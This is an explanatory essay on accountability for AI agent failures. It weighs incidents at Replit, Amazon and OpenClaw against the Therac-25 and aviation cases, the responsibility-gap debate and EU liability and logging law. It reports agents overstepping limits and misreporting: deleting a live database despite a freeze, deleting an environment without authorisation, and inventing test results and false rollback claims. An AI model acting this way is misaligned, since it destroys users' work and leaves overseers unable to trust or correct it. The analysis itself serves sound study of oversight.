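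The Amazon outage fits this description well. Amazon's engineers had let Kiro work on a problem, but as Huang points out, nobody had authorised it to judge that deleting the environment was the right solution.

A Google DeepMind framework for delegating work to AI advises people not to assign a task unless software can verify the outcome. Huang treats this advice as a strict rule and says that an instruction that fails it has "granted a license". Few everyday tasks would pass, since nobody can formally specify a good email to a client. But people can often specify part of the outcome, and here a rule that the email must not mention any other customer would have been enough.

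The Replit case fits less well. Huang attributes the damage to a series of many operations, none of which triggered a hard stop. But an agent can empty a database with one command. Lemkin had also explicitly limited the agent's authority by ruling out changes, and nothing in the system enforced that limit.

### Who was in a position to repair it

Shi and DiFranzo argue that an agent can be "highly observable and still be institutionally unaccountable", because the companies behind it each control only part of what happens. A model provider may document its safeguards carefully, but the deployer gives the agent too much access. A policy team may require approval for payments, but the interface shows the approval prompt after the money has gone. Each group can point to work it did properly, while the person with the complaint still has nobody to fix the problem.

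One review of 63 papers and documents found that six clearly placed a checkpoint before the action that mattered. Four clearly described a check that was independent of the agent, and two a way to recover. Only one person did the main coding, and the sample covers what developers published, so the systems may have had better controls.

The institutional view is most convincing about why harm lasts. All complex systems make errors, and an error does much less damage if someone has the authority and means to correct it. The view explains less about why the error happened, since a company with an excellent complaints office could still have sent the email.

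### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat patients with X-rays or directly with electrons. The X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, with equipment in its path to convert and weaken it. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e". The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the software checked for edits only while the first one was being set. The software didn't detect her correction, and the machine fired a strong, concentrated beam at the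 patient. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, instead of the prescribed 180.

The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed amount, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator's instructions explained the code only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient died five months later.

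An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same software fault but hurt nobody, because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the fault only blew fuses, most often when new students were learning to use the machine. AECL left some of these hardware safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

Hattab presents the case as a classic interface failure. But Leveson and Turner, whose investigation he cites, call the user interface "really a side issue". They also think it is misleading to blame only a software error. They list several contributing factors, including missing hardware safeguards, poor software engineering, unrealistic estimates of risk, and managers who did not follow up reports of accidents.

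Hattab has a good case about the second dose. A message like "possible overdose, do not continue" might well have stopped the operator from pressing the key. No message could have prevented the first dose, which was over before she could read anything. The machine also could not have displayed the right warning without a sensor that could tell a huge dose from a small one.

The next injury had yet another cause. AECL's engineers told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. According to the hospital's physicist, they also said they knew of no other cases, although AECL knew of at least one. The hospital put the machine back into service, and four days later it fatally injured another patient. A different answer from AECL might have saved him, even if the software and the screen had stayed the same.

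### A test with two comparisons

A single label for the whole Therac-25 case hides these differences, so it makes sense to take each harm separately and make two comparisons:

1. Keep the model and improve the interface. Would the person have known in time?
2. Keep the interface and improve the model. Would that have avoided the harm?

| | A better model would have avoided the harm | A better model would not have avoided it |
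|---|---|---|
| **The person would have known in time** | Either fix could have worked | Interface failure |
| **The person would not have known in time** | AI failure | Look at permissions, stop controls and the organisations involved |

The improvements to the model or interface have to be realistic, since a perfect model would avoid every harm and a perfect interface would reveal every error. It is reasonable to expect the model to follow the instructions in its input and report results accurately, and the interface to show the person relevant facts the system already holds, early enough to use them. A prompt that makes the agent wait for approval belongs with permissions, because it changes what the agent is allowed to do as well as informing the person.

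If we treat the machine's software as the counterpart of the AI model, the first dose at Tyler was a software failure. Fixing either the software or the interface could have prevented the second dose.

### Replit and OpenClaw

The test gives the following answers for the main harms in the Replit and OpenClaw cases.

| Harm | Would a better interface have told the person in time? | Would a better model have avoided it? |
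|---|---|---|
| Replit: invented records and test results | Yes, by showing test results that the agent had not written | Yes, by reporting that the feature did not work |
| Replit: deleted data | Probably, by showing that the agent was working on the live database | Yes, by obeying the freeze |
| Replit: false statement about rollback | Yes, by listing the saved versions next to the database | Yes, by checking or admitting uncertainty |
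| OpenClaw: lost instruction | Perhaps, by showing that the instruction had gone | Probably not |
| OpenClaw: stop commands that had no effect | No, Yue already knew | Only if the commands reached the model |

The deletion at Replit may have been partly a failure of the interface. A warning that appeared as the command ran would have come too late, but the interface could have shown Lemkin days earlier that the agent's experiments and the live app shared a database. A label reading "live data" might have prompted him to separate them. It might also have made no difference, since he kept working after he saw the agent overwrite records.

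Improving either the model or the interface could have helped with all three Replit harms, so the test does not favour one over the other. Replit made changes to both, but its most dependable fix was separating the databases, which involved neither the model nor the interface.

In the OpenClaw case, a better model would have worked from the same incomplete text, though a cautious one might still have asked before deleting in bulk. A notice that the instruction was missing could have alerted Yue. But software that can detect a missing instruction could also restore it, so fixing the harness's memory is the better solution.

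Once Yue was sending stop commands, she needed control more than information. Woods and Sarter make the same point about pilots, who gain little from seeing what a system is doing if they cannot direct it. The failure was in the AI unless her commands never reached the model, in which case the fault was in the stop control.

Both comparisons also assume that people's habits stay the same, which is doubtful. Norman later wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent. Halving a model's mistakes may therefore prevent less than half of the harm if its users stop checking.

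### Reasons that no display can show

The main objection to the interface view is that an interface can only display information the system provides. If a model's explanations of its actions are unreliable, adding a "reasons" panel presents them more attractively without making them more reliable. Hattab himself considers a readable but misleading explanation worse than none.

People can correct many errors without knowing why they happened. Norman gives an example from a 1987 incident report. A plane's second officer was feeding all three engines from tank number 2, but the gauge for tank number 3 was falling. He didn't know why, but he told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. Meanwhile, the captain noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right. The autopilot had been compensating for a large fuel leak, and by then the plane was about 2,000 pounds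 out of balance.

An agent's interface could display the same kind of remark, such as "The request names one client, but the query returned two." This wouldn't explain the model's reasons, but it would have been enough to stop the email. Lemkin also recovered his data before anyone had explained the deletion.

This reply is strong for errors that leave a mismatch between two things the system records, but weaker when the agent makes an assumption it never writes down, as with the non-resident prices for the aquarium. It also addresses only how to correct an error, not how to prevent the next one.

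Norman also concedes a point that makes the two views harder to separate. Any competent programmer could write a warning for a fuel leak, he says, but nobody knew how to build a system that would notice the next, different anomaly and mention it at the right moment. That would take more intelligence, so he concludes that the automation of his day was not powerful enough. Language models have made part of this easier, because they can comment on almost any trace. But a model that comments on its own work may repeat its mistake, and if it comments too often, people will ignore it. Norman also warned against excessive comments, comparing badly designed feedback to a nagging back-seat driver.

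### Whether blaming the AI excuses its designers

Critics of the AI view worry that it excuses designers. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a common pattern in which the people responsible for a system blame an accident on an erratic individual in an otherwise working system. The search for causes then tends to stop. Investigators of an AI failure can likewise settle for "the agent panicked" before anyone asks why a test agent could reach live data.

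Calling an incident a failure of the AI can become an excuse, but only if people talk about the AI as though nobody had built it. Replit's chief executive admitted that the agent had deleted the data, called this unacceptable and changed the product around the agent. The underlying model has designers too, so saying that it ignored an instruction is a criticism of the company that trained it, which may be able to do something about the problem.

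A model provider can blame the interface, and the maker of the interface can blame the user for not reading a prompt. Woods and Sarter report that when designers heard about problems between pilots and automation, some replied that the system had "performed as designed". Woods and Sarter also quote a commentator who defined an interface as an arbitrary line drawn "to apportion the blame for malfunctions". They don't want to replace "pilot error" with "designer error" either, because accidents always have several contributing causes.

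That is a good reason to avoid a single verdict, but a company still has to decide what to change first. It can usually narrow an agent's permissions the same day, while a provider may need months to train a better model. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective on the case, Leveson notes that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls them. Lemkin's written freeze had a similar weakness, since it worked only if the model it was meant to restrain followed it.

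### What depends on the label

The label affects who has to act, what investigators write down and what anyone tests afterwards.

| Label | Who can fix it | What the incident report should include | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure | The model's provider | The model version and the exact text it received | Whether the model follows the instruction over many runs |
| Interface failure | The maker of the product | What the user saw, and when | Whether users notice a planted error in time |
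| Authorisation failure | The deployer's administrator | The permissions in force and who granted them | Whether the system blocks a forbidden action |
| Institutional failure | Managers at the companies involved | Who received the complaint and what they did | Whether a trial complaint leads to a repair |

Blaming the wrong part for a failure can lead to harm in later cases. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, but its engineers could not reproduce the fault. The company modified the switch system and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. That December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed unexplained burns after treatment. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, because of the announced improvement, the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably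 caused the Hamilton overdose as well.

Companies that attribute every failure to the AI will tend to test only the model. Shi and DiFranzo note that a model can score well on a benchmark while its harness gives it far too much access, or produce an excellent plan while the approval step comes too late. They suggest also scoring whether an agent stays within its authority, pauses before a serious change and recovers from errors. Outsiders can see little testing. Huang notes that of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 25 had no published internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing.

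Some of the most useful tests don't need a model. An engineer can test whether Replit's separation of databases works by logging in as the agent, typing the delete command by hand and checking whether the live database blocks it.

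## Who is responsible when nobody can say why the agent acted?

Deciding what to change after an incident doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Suppose the company in the email example has a full trace and has narrowed the agent's access to the customer table, but nobody can say why the model put a second customer's details in the draft. The second customer may want someone to explain the leak, admit fault, pay for any loss or prevent another one. People call all of these "taking responsibility", but each requires different evidence.

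### Four meanings of "responsible"

| What the customer wants | What this takes | Does anyone need to know why the model wrote the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | An account of what happened and of the company's own decisions | Only for the part about the model |
| Blame for whoever deserves it | Evidence of what people knew and what they could have done | Usually not |
| Compensation | A rule about who pays | Not if the rule applies regardless of fault |
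| A repair | Someone with the power to change the system | Not to narrow the access, but probably to correct the model |

The company can explain a good deal without looking inside the model. The administrator can say why the agent had access to the whole table, and the employee can say what the request was meant to achieve. Both explain human conduct, which is what a forum in Bovens's sense asks for. But if the customer asks why the agent used her details when it didn't need them, an honest company has to say it doesn't know.

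Blame depends mostly on what people knew. If an administrator had already seen the agent mix up customers and left its access unchanged, the administrator deserves some blame regardless of how the model produced the action. The model's workings might matter if they revealed careless training, because the provider would then share the blame.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to pay. An insurer could compensate the customer even if nobody had explained the leak or changed any settings.

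### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that some machines leave nobody to blame. It begins with ordinary machines, which have manuals describing what they will do. An operator who switches one on can therefore predict its behaviour and accepts responsibility for the results. Even a candle has a sort of unwritten manual. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

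Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Perhaps nobody has that control over a machine that learns from experience. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but could not have predicted this wait. The lift also learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

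His argument is mainly about blame. He treats moral and legal responsibility together, but notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The executive could be compensated even if nobody deserved blame.

The argument only partly fits today's agents. The machines Matthias describes keep learning while in use, but an agent's model usually stays the same between runs and only its input changes. A company can therefore test the agent on thousands of sample requests and estimate how often it leaks something. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly does not rule out errors.

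But people often deserve blame for taking a known risk. Suppose tests show that the email agent mixes up customers in one email out of 1,000, and the company sends 20,000 a month. The company can't predict which emails will leak, but it should expect about 20 leaks a month, and it chose to send every email without a check. People can criticise that choice without understanding the model. Matthias's argument is stronger for kinds of failure that nobody had seen or had reason to test for.

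### Too many contributors

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, lists the four barriers she identified:

- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to pick out who is responsible.
- Bugs: people accept faults as a normal part of software, so nobody has to answer for them.
- Blaming the computer: people point to the machine and stop looking.
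- Ownership without liability: companies own and sell software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

All four could arise in the email case. The model's provider, the harness's developer, the administrator and the employee can each truthfully say that others contributed to the leak. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites research suggesting that AI companies may create this situation on purpose.

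Matthias's problem is that nobody had enough control. Better records can help much more with Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, which can arise when several people had some control. A record of who granted each permission and who approved each step would help the company identify the people involved, even if it never learned what happened inside the model.

Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, with many people responsible for the same harm. That describes the email case better than a gap does. But having five responsible parties may not help a customer unless one of them has to deal with her complaint.

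### Tracing an action to a person

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what kind of control would keep people responsible for what a machine does. They write mainly about weapons but also apply their answer to self-driving cars. They set two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it. Software that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background lacked tracking. It worked well until someone gave it a photograph of a husky in the snow. An email agent might likewise keep customers' information separate only because their records usually arrive in separate queries, and then mix it up when one query returns two customers' records.

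Tracing means that at least one person who designed or uses the system can understand both what it is capable of and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Philosophers use the idea for cases like the drunk driver, who cannot control the car when it crashes but is responsible because they chose earlier to drink and drive. Tracing is different from following a log, because an engineer could have a complete log of an agent's run and still find nobody who both understood the risk and accepted responsibility for it.

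Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how this can happen in an army. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. In the email case, the harness's developers might know that the agent sometimes mixes up customers' records and expect users to check every draft. The employee might accept responsibility for the email but believe that the agent keeps those records separate.

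Nobody has to explain a particular action to meet the tracing condition. An administrator who knows that the agent may use anything its query returns, and who accepts responsibility for leaks, could meet it without knowing why the model wrote a particular sentence. A company can arrange this in advance through training and clear job descriptions. It is less clear how much understanding is enough. If the person must be able to foresee most of what the agent might do, few would qualify, but a general awareness that agents make mistakes seems too little.

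### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that our existing practices of holding people responsible can cope with new technology. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of the dispute to older disagreements about what responsibility is. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, also identifies philosophers who accept that there are gaps but see little reason to worry.

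In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. When every option would wrong someone, handing the choice to a machine may spare a person the burden of making it. That might apply to a hospital with too few beds, but the email did not involve a tragic choice.

A more practical reply is that whoever deploys an agent accepts responsibility in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. This person can't predict or control how the coin lands, but can't blame the coin either, because they knowingly chose a random method. A company that lets an agent write to its customers has also chosen a method it can't fully predict. The comparison fits errors the company knew were possible, such as mixing up customers. It is weaker for errors nobody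 had imagined, since a coin has only two outcomes and everyone knows both.

Accepting responsibility in advance deals well with blame and payment. The company can promise to compensate anyone the agent harms, and it can't complain if people criticise it for taking the risk. It can also explain why it chose the agent and how it tested it. But it still can't tell the customer how her details got into the email, because nobody has the necessary facts about the model.

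The promise also doesn't give the company the power to retrain a faulty model, and the provider may have promised the customer nothing. Tigard's reply is limited in a similar way, because even if people can always agree on who should answer for an agent, that person may be unable to explain why it acted. The remaining gap is smaller than the one Matthias describes, and is more a lack of knowledge and of power to make repairs than a lack of someone to blame.

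### What "autonomous" can hide

People may stop looking for a responsible person once someone calls the agent autonomous. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out that the word has two meanings. Engineers use it for a system that carries out steps without an instruction for each one. Philosophers who follow Kant use it for the ability to give oneself moral principles, which they consider the basis of moral responsibility. Current agents are autonomous only in the engineers' sense, but "the agent acted autonomously" can sound as though responsibility has passed to the software.

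Medsker and Virmani use "accountability vacuum" to describe what happens when agents can take consequential actions but society's ways of assigning responsibility and repairing harm have not kept up. They attribute this to three causes: nobody controls every link in the chain, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing rules assume that humans make decisions one after another. They also argue that many supposedly autonomous systems depend on unseen workers who label data and correct errors, and that these workers can be exposed to liability.

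They advise looking for the human decisions behind an agent's action. If an agent deletes a live system, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. This is a good rule for incident reports. Anyone who writes "the agent autonomously emailed the client" should also name the person who gave the agent access to the customer table.

Medsker and Virmani go too far when they claim that an apparent decision by the system is "always" the product of choices people made. The administrator's decision to grant access only made the leak possible, as the misconfigured role did at Amazon, and nobody chose to reveal the customer's details. They themselves say that an agent's actions emerge from interactions that no individual fully controls.

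### The person who clicked "approve"

People looking for someone to blame often settle on the person closest to the accident. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the human operator.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known about problems with a clogged pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

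Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right correction, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but this plane still had the old ones.

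Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes. She objects that public accounts focused on those mistakes and paid much less attention to the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped the situation.

An approval button can put a user in the same position. Suppose the harness had asked the employee to approve "send_email", and the employee had clicked yes. The log would then show one human decision immediately before the leak, with the employee's name and the time. The administrator granted the access months earlier, probably in a different system. No log of the run would show who designed an approval prompt without the customers' names, so anyone using the log to assign blame would find the employee.

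Huang argues that the further a human decision is from the result, the harder it is to say that the person meaningfully authorised it. The employee approved the email just before it went out, but may still have known very little about what was in it. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, so approving an ordinary-looking email is not an unusual lapse. It would be fair to blame the employee if the prompt had shown both customers' names and the employee had the time to read it and the authority to refuse. Otherwise, the click is weak evidence that the employee meaningfully authorised the email.

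A policy brief from George Mason University (2026) warns that this pattern is now emerging in commercial uses of agents. It compares them to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's safety driver was supposed to take over in an emergency but, according to the brief, could not do so in practice. This account may be too generous to the driver, since Elish describes a video of her glancing down into her lap before the crash. But the software also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo safety features were off because Uber's system was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault.

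The nearest human doesn't always take the blame. In the Therac-25 case, newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. A company whose agent leaks data should therefore be slow to publicly blame an employee. Elish also warns that people who believe an accident was their fault may not use their legal rights. They may be slow to report it too, which would delay the correction.

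### Who could have prevented the harm

Kolt, a legal scholar, treats AI agents as a new case of the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a client, relies on an agent, such as a lawyer, who usually knows more about the work and has some freedom in how to do it. The common law therefore gives human agents duties, including a duty to tell the principal facts the principal would want to know. Kolt uses this law as a guide and does not claim that it applies directly to AI. An AI agent could hardly fulfil the duty to inform while its reports about itself remain unreliable.

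The usual ways of controlling human agents work badly on AI agents. A bonus or a fine has no effect on software that doesn't value money. Developers could build an agent that cared about its own money, but this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. People can't closely monitor an agent that works much faster than they do. Other AI agents could monitor it, but they can fail in the same ways.

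Any penalty therefore has to fall on people or companies. Kolt warns against choosing them by blame alone, because designers and operators could point to the agent's autonomy to excuse themselves. Reducing a company's liability when it had less control would also reward companies for leaving their agents uncontrolled. Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The evidence could include who had seen safety test results and who could change the agent's design or operation.

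In the email case, people can judge who is responsible without knowing why the model wrote the sentence. The employee could have done little to prevent the leak and probably can't afford to compensate the customer. The company set the permissions, could have added a check for other customers' names, and can pay. The provider's share of responsibility might grow if the same model mixed up records at many companies, since only the provider could correct the model.

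Kolt's two questions can have different answers, though. A small firm may control an agent's permissions while a large provider has most of the money, and the proposal doesn't settle which should count for more. Surprising failures raise another problem, because the common law generally limits a principal's liability for negligence to foreseeable harm. Kolt is unsure whether this limit suits systems so hard to predict. If courts kept it, companies might not have to pay for the least predictable failures, where Matthias's argument is strongest. Without it, companies would sometimes have to pay for harm they could not realistically have prevented.

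The rule could also affect whether anyone looks for an explanation. A company that has to pay for a leak whatever its cause has a good reason to find the cause and prevent another leak. If it pays only when someone can prove it was at fault, it may prefer not to keep detailed records.

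## What does the law require of records, and who loses when they are missing?

Few laws yet require anyone to keep a record of what an ordinary AI agent did. The European Union has detailed logging rules, but they start in December 2027 and cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Until then, missing records matter mostly in disputes, where the result can depend on who has the burden of proof. The injured person normally has it, so a missing log often helps the company. Some newer rules shift part of the burden to the company, but they exclude many of the losses agents cause.

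### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or lift.

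| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | The same dates |
| Explain certain decisions to the people affected (Article 86) | Deployer, for Annex III only | 2 August 2026 |

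The logging rules for Annex III systems were due to take effect in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the model inside an agent would count as a significant change.

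Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. But the appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The one detailed list is for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The Act has no such list for agents, so an agent's log might comply without showing who approved an action.

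Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 26 sets the same limit for deployers. This matters for agents because their records are often split among companies. Drawing on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that the law assigns duties to roles such as provider and deployer, which are hard to match to an agent assembled from several companies' parts.

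Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stop them. Huang objects that the article doesn't specify the level at which oversight must operate. A company could argue that a person who approves each tool call is overseeing the agent, even if nobody considers their combined effect. Technical standards may settle this, but they were among the late documents.

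### Whether a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk

Classification depends mainly on the intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, contracts and marketing. An agent sold to screen job applicants falls under Annex III, but one sold to answer customers' emails or write code generally doesn't. The company in the email example would therefore have no logging duty under the Act, even after 2027. The duty probably wouldn't cover the agents in the Replit, Amazon and OpenClaw incidents either.

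General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system can be high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. An agent advertised for "any office task" might therefore be high-risk, while one whose provider clearly rules out hiring decisions probably would not be. Foreseeable misuse does not by itself change the intended purpose, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). If an employer uses an agent to rank applicants despite such an exclusion, Article 25 can make the employer legally the provider, with a provider's duties.

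Two other points in the draft would make more agents count as high-risk. When an agent supplies data to a system that makes decisions, the Commission would treat the two as one system. An agent that collects information about loan applicants could therefore be part of a high-risk system even if it never approves a loan. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that having a person approve the result doesn't remove high-risk status either.

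The guidelines may still change. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish the final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amended Act mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that inspection bodies use to state which technologies they are qualified to assess.

### Rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses an AI system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, to make a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". A rejected job applicant could learn that software had ranked her below the cut-off and that her lack of a certificate had counted against her. It is unclear whether the employer would also have to explain why the model gave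 the certificate so much weight.

The right to an explanation formally began in August 2026, but probably no one can use it yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market may also cover the duty to explain.

An older right is more useful for now. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a decision that a company made about them solely by automated means, if it had legal or similarly significant effects. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check.

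The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the customer could not easily understand them. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the credit firm believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

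The credit firm knew its formula, so the dispute was about secrecy. A company whose agent turns down a loan application may not know what procedure the agent actually applied. It can't safely pass on the agent's explanation, which may be plausible but wrong. If it saved the original input, it could rerun the agent many times with different personal data and report how often the result changed. That would show the applicant which facts tended to matter, but not what caused this particular refusal.

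### The leaked email under data protection law

Neither right to an explanation helps the second customer in the email example, because the agent only disclosed her details and made no decision about her. But the GDPR gives her other rights, and two earlier rulings from the same court show how they relate to records.

In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a man wanted to know who at his bank had looked at his data. The court held that he could find out when and for what purpose people had consulted it, which the bank's logs could show. He was not generally entitled to the names of employees who had followed the bank's instructions. The customer could probably use this ruling to ask when the company's agent read her record and why the company was using her data. It would not clearly entitle her to the rest of the trace.

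*Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023) concerned a cyberattack on the Bulgarian tax authority that exposed the data of millions of people. The court held that the organisation responsible for the data must prove that its security measures were appropriate. Here missing records hurt the company, because it will struggle to prove that its precautions were adequate if it can't show what the agent was allowed to read or what checks it ran before sending emails. The customer still has to prove that the leak harmed her.

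The GDPR also discourages companies from keeping everything, because it requires them to hold no more personal data than they need. A complete trace of the email agent's run would contain both customers' records. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, since logging meant to protect people can become a form of surveillance. They suggest letting different people see different parts of a log, and keeping evidence of incidents longer than routine data.

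### Which losses the new product liability rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It counts software as a product, including online software, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It covers products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this cut-off in May 2026, and some sources still give 9 December. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

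Older products stay under the 1985 rules. An agent launched in November 2026 could move to the new rules if an update substantially modified it. If no more specific safety rule applies, the update would have to change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also change or increase the danger. Routine updates might not qualify.

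Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and only for certain losses. These exclude much of what goes wrong with agents.

| What the agent did | Can the user claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Overheated a home and injured someone | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Deleted the only copies of private photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Deleted an inbox used for both private and work email | Probably not, because the data had a professional use |
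| Emptied a company's database | No |
| Deleted private files that the user restored for free from a backup | Probably not, because there was no material loss |
| Sent €800 to the wrong person | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Revealed a customer's details | No, though the GDPR may provide compensation |

Lemkin's loss would not qualify under the directive, both because the data belonged to a business project and because he got it back. Yue might have had a claim in Europe if her inbox was entirely private, but it is less clear whom she could have claimed against. OpenClaw is open-source software, and the directive excludes such software when people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that built OpenClaw into a commercial product could still be liable.

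### How a court can presume a defect

Suppose a woman in Spain pays for an agent that first went on sale in 2027. She asks it to remove duplicate photos from her private online storage, and it deletes the only copies of ten years of family pictures. She sues the manufacturer. She normally has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. The directive eases this burden of proof in several steps.

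1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Her typed request and a list of the missing files might be enough.
2. At her request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, such as the trace. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that she can easily understand.
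3. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the agent was defective.
4. Once she has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the loss if the loss is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
5. If she has the evidence but still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the cause, for example because the technology is complex, she has to show only that it is likely. The court must then presume it.
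6. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

Step 5 deals most directly with an agent whose behaviour nobody can explain. The recitals of the European Union directive, the explanatory notes before its articles, give the example of a claimant who could prove a causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She doesn't have to explain those workings, or how they make her case harder to prove, but she still needs evidence that a defect was likely. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, though the recitals describe it as less demanding than the high degree of probability that national courts often require.

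Court-ordered disclosure will be new in much of Europe. It has long been common in England and Ireland, but many EU countries had very limited rules on it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

### When the agent's logs do not exist

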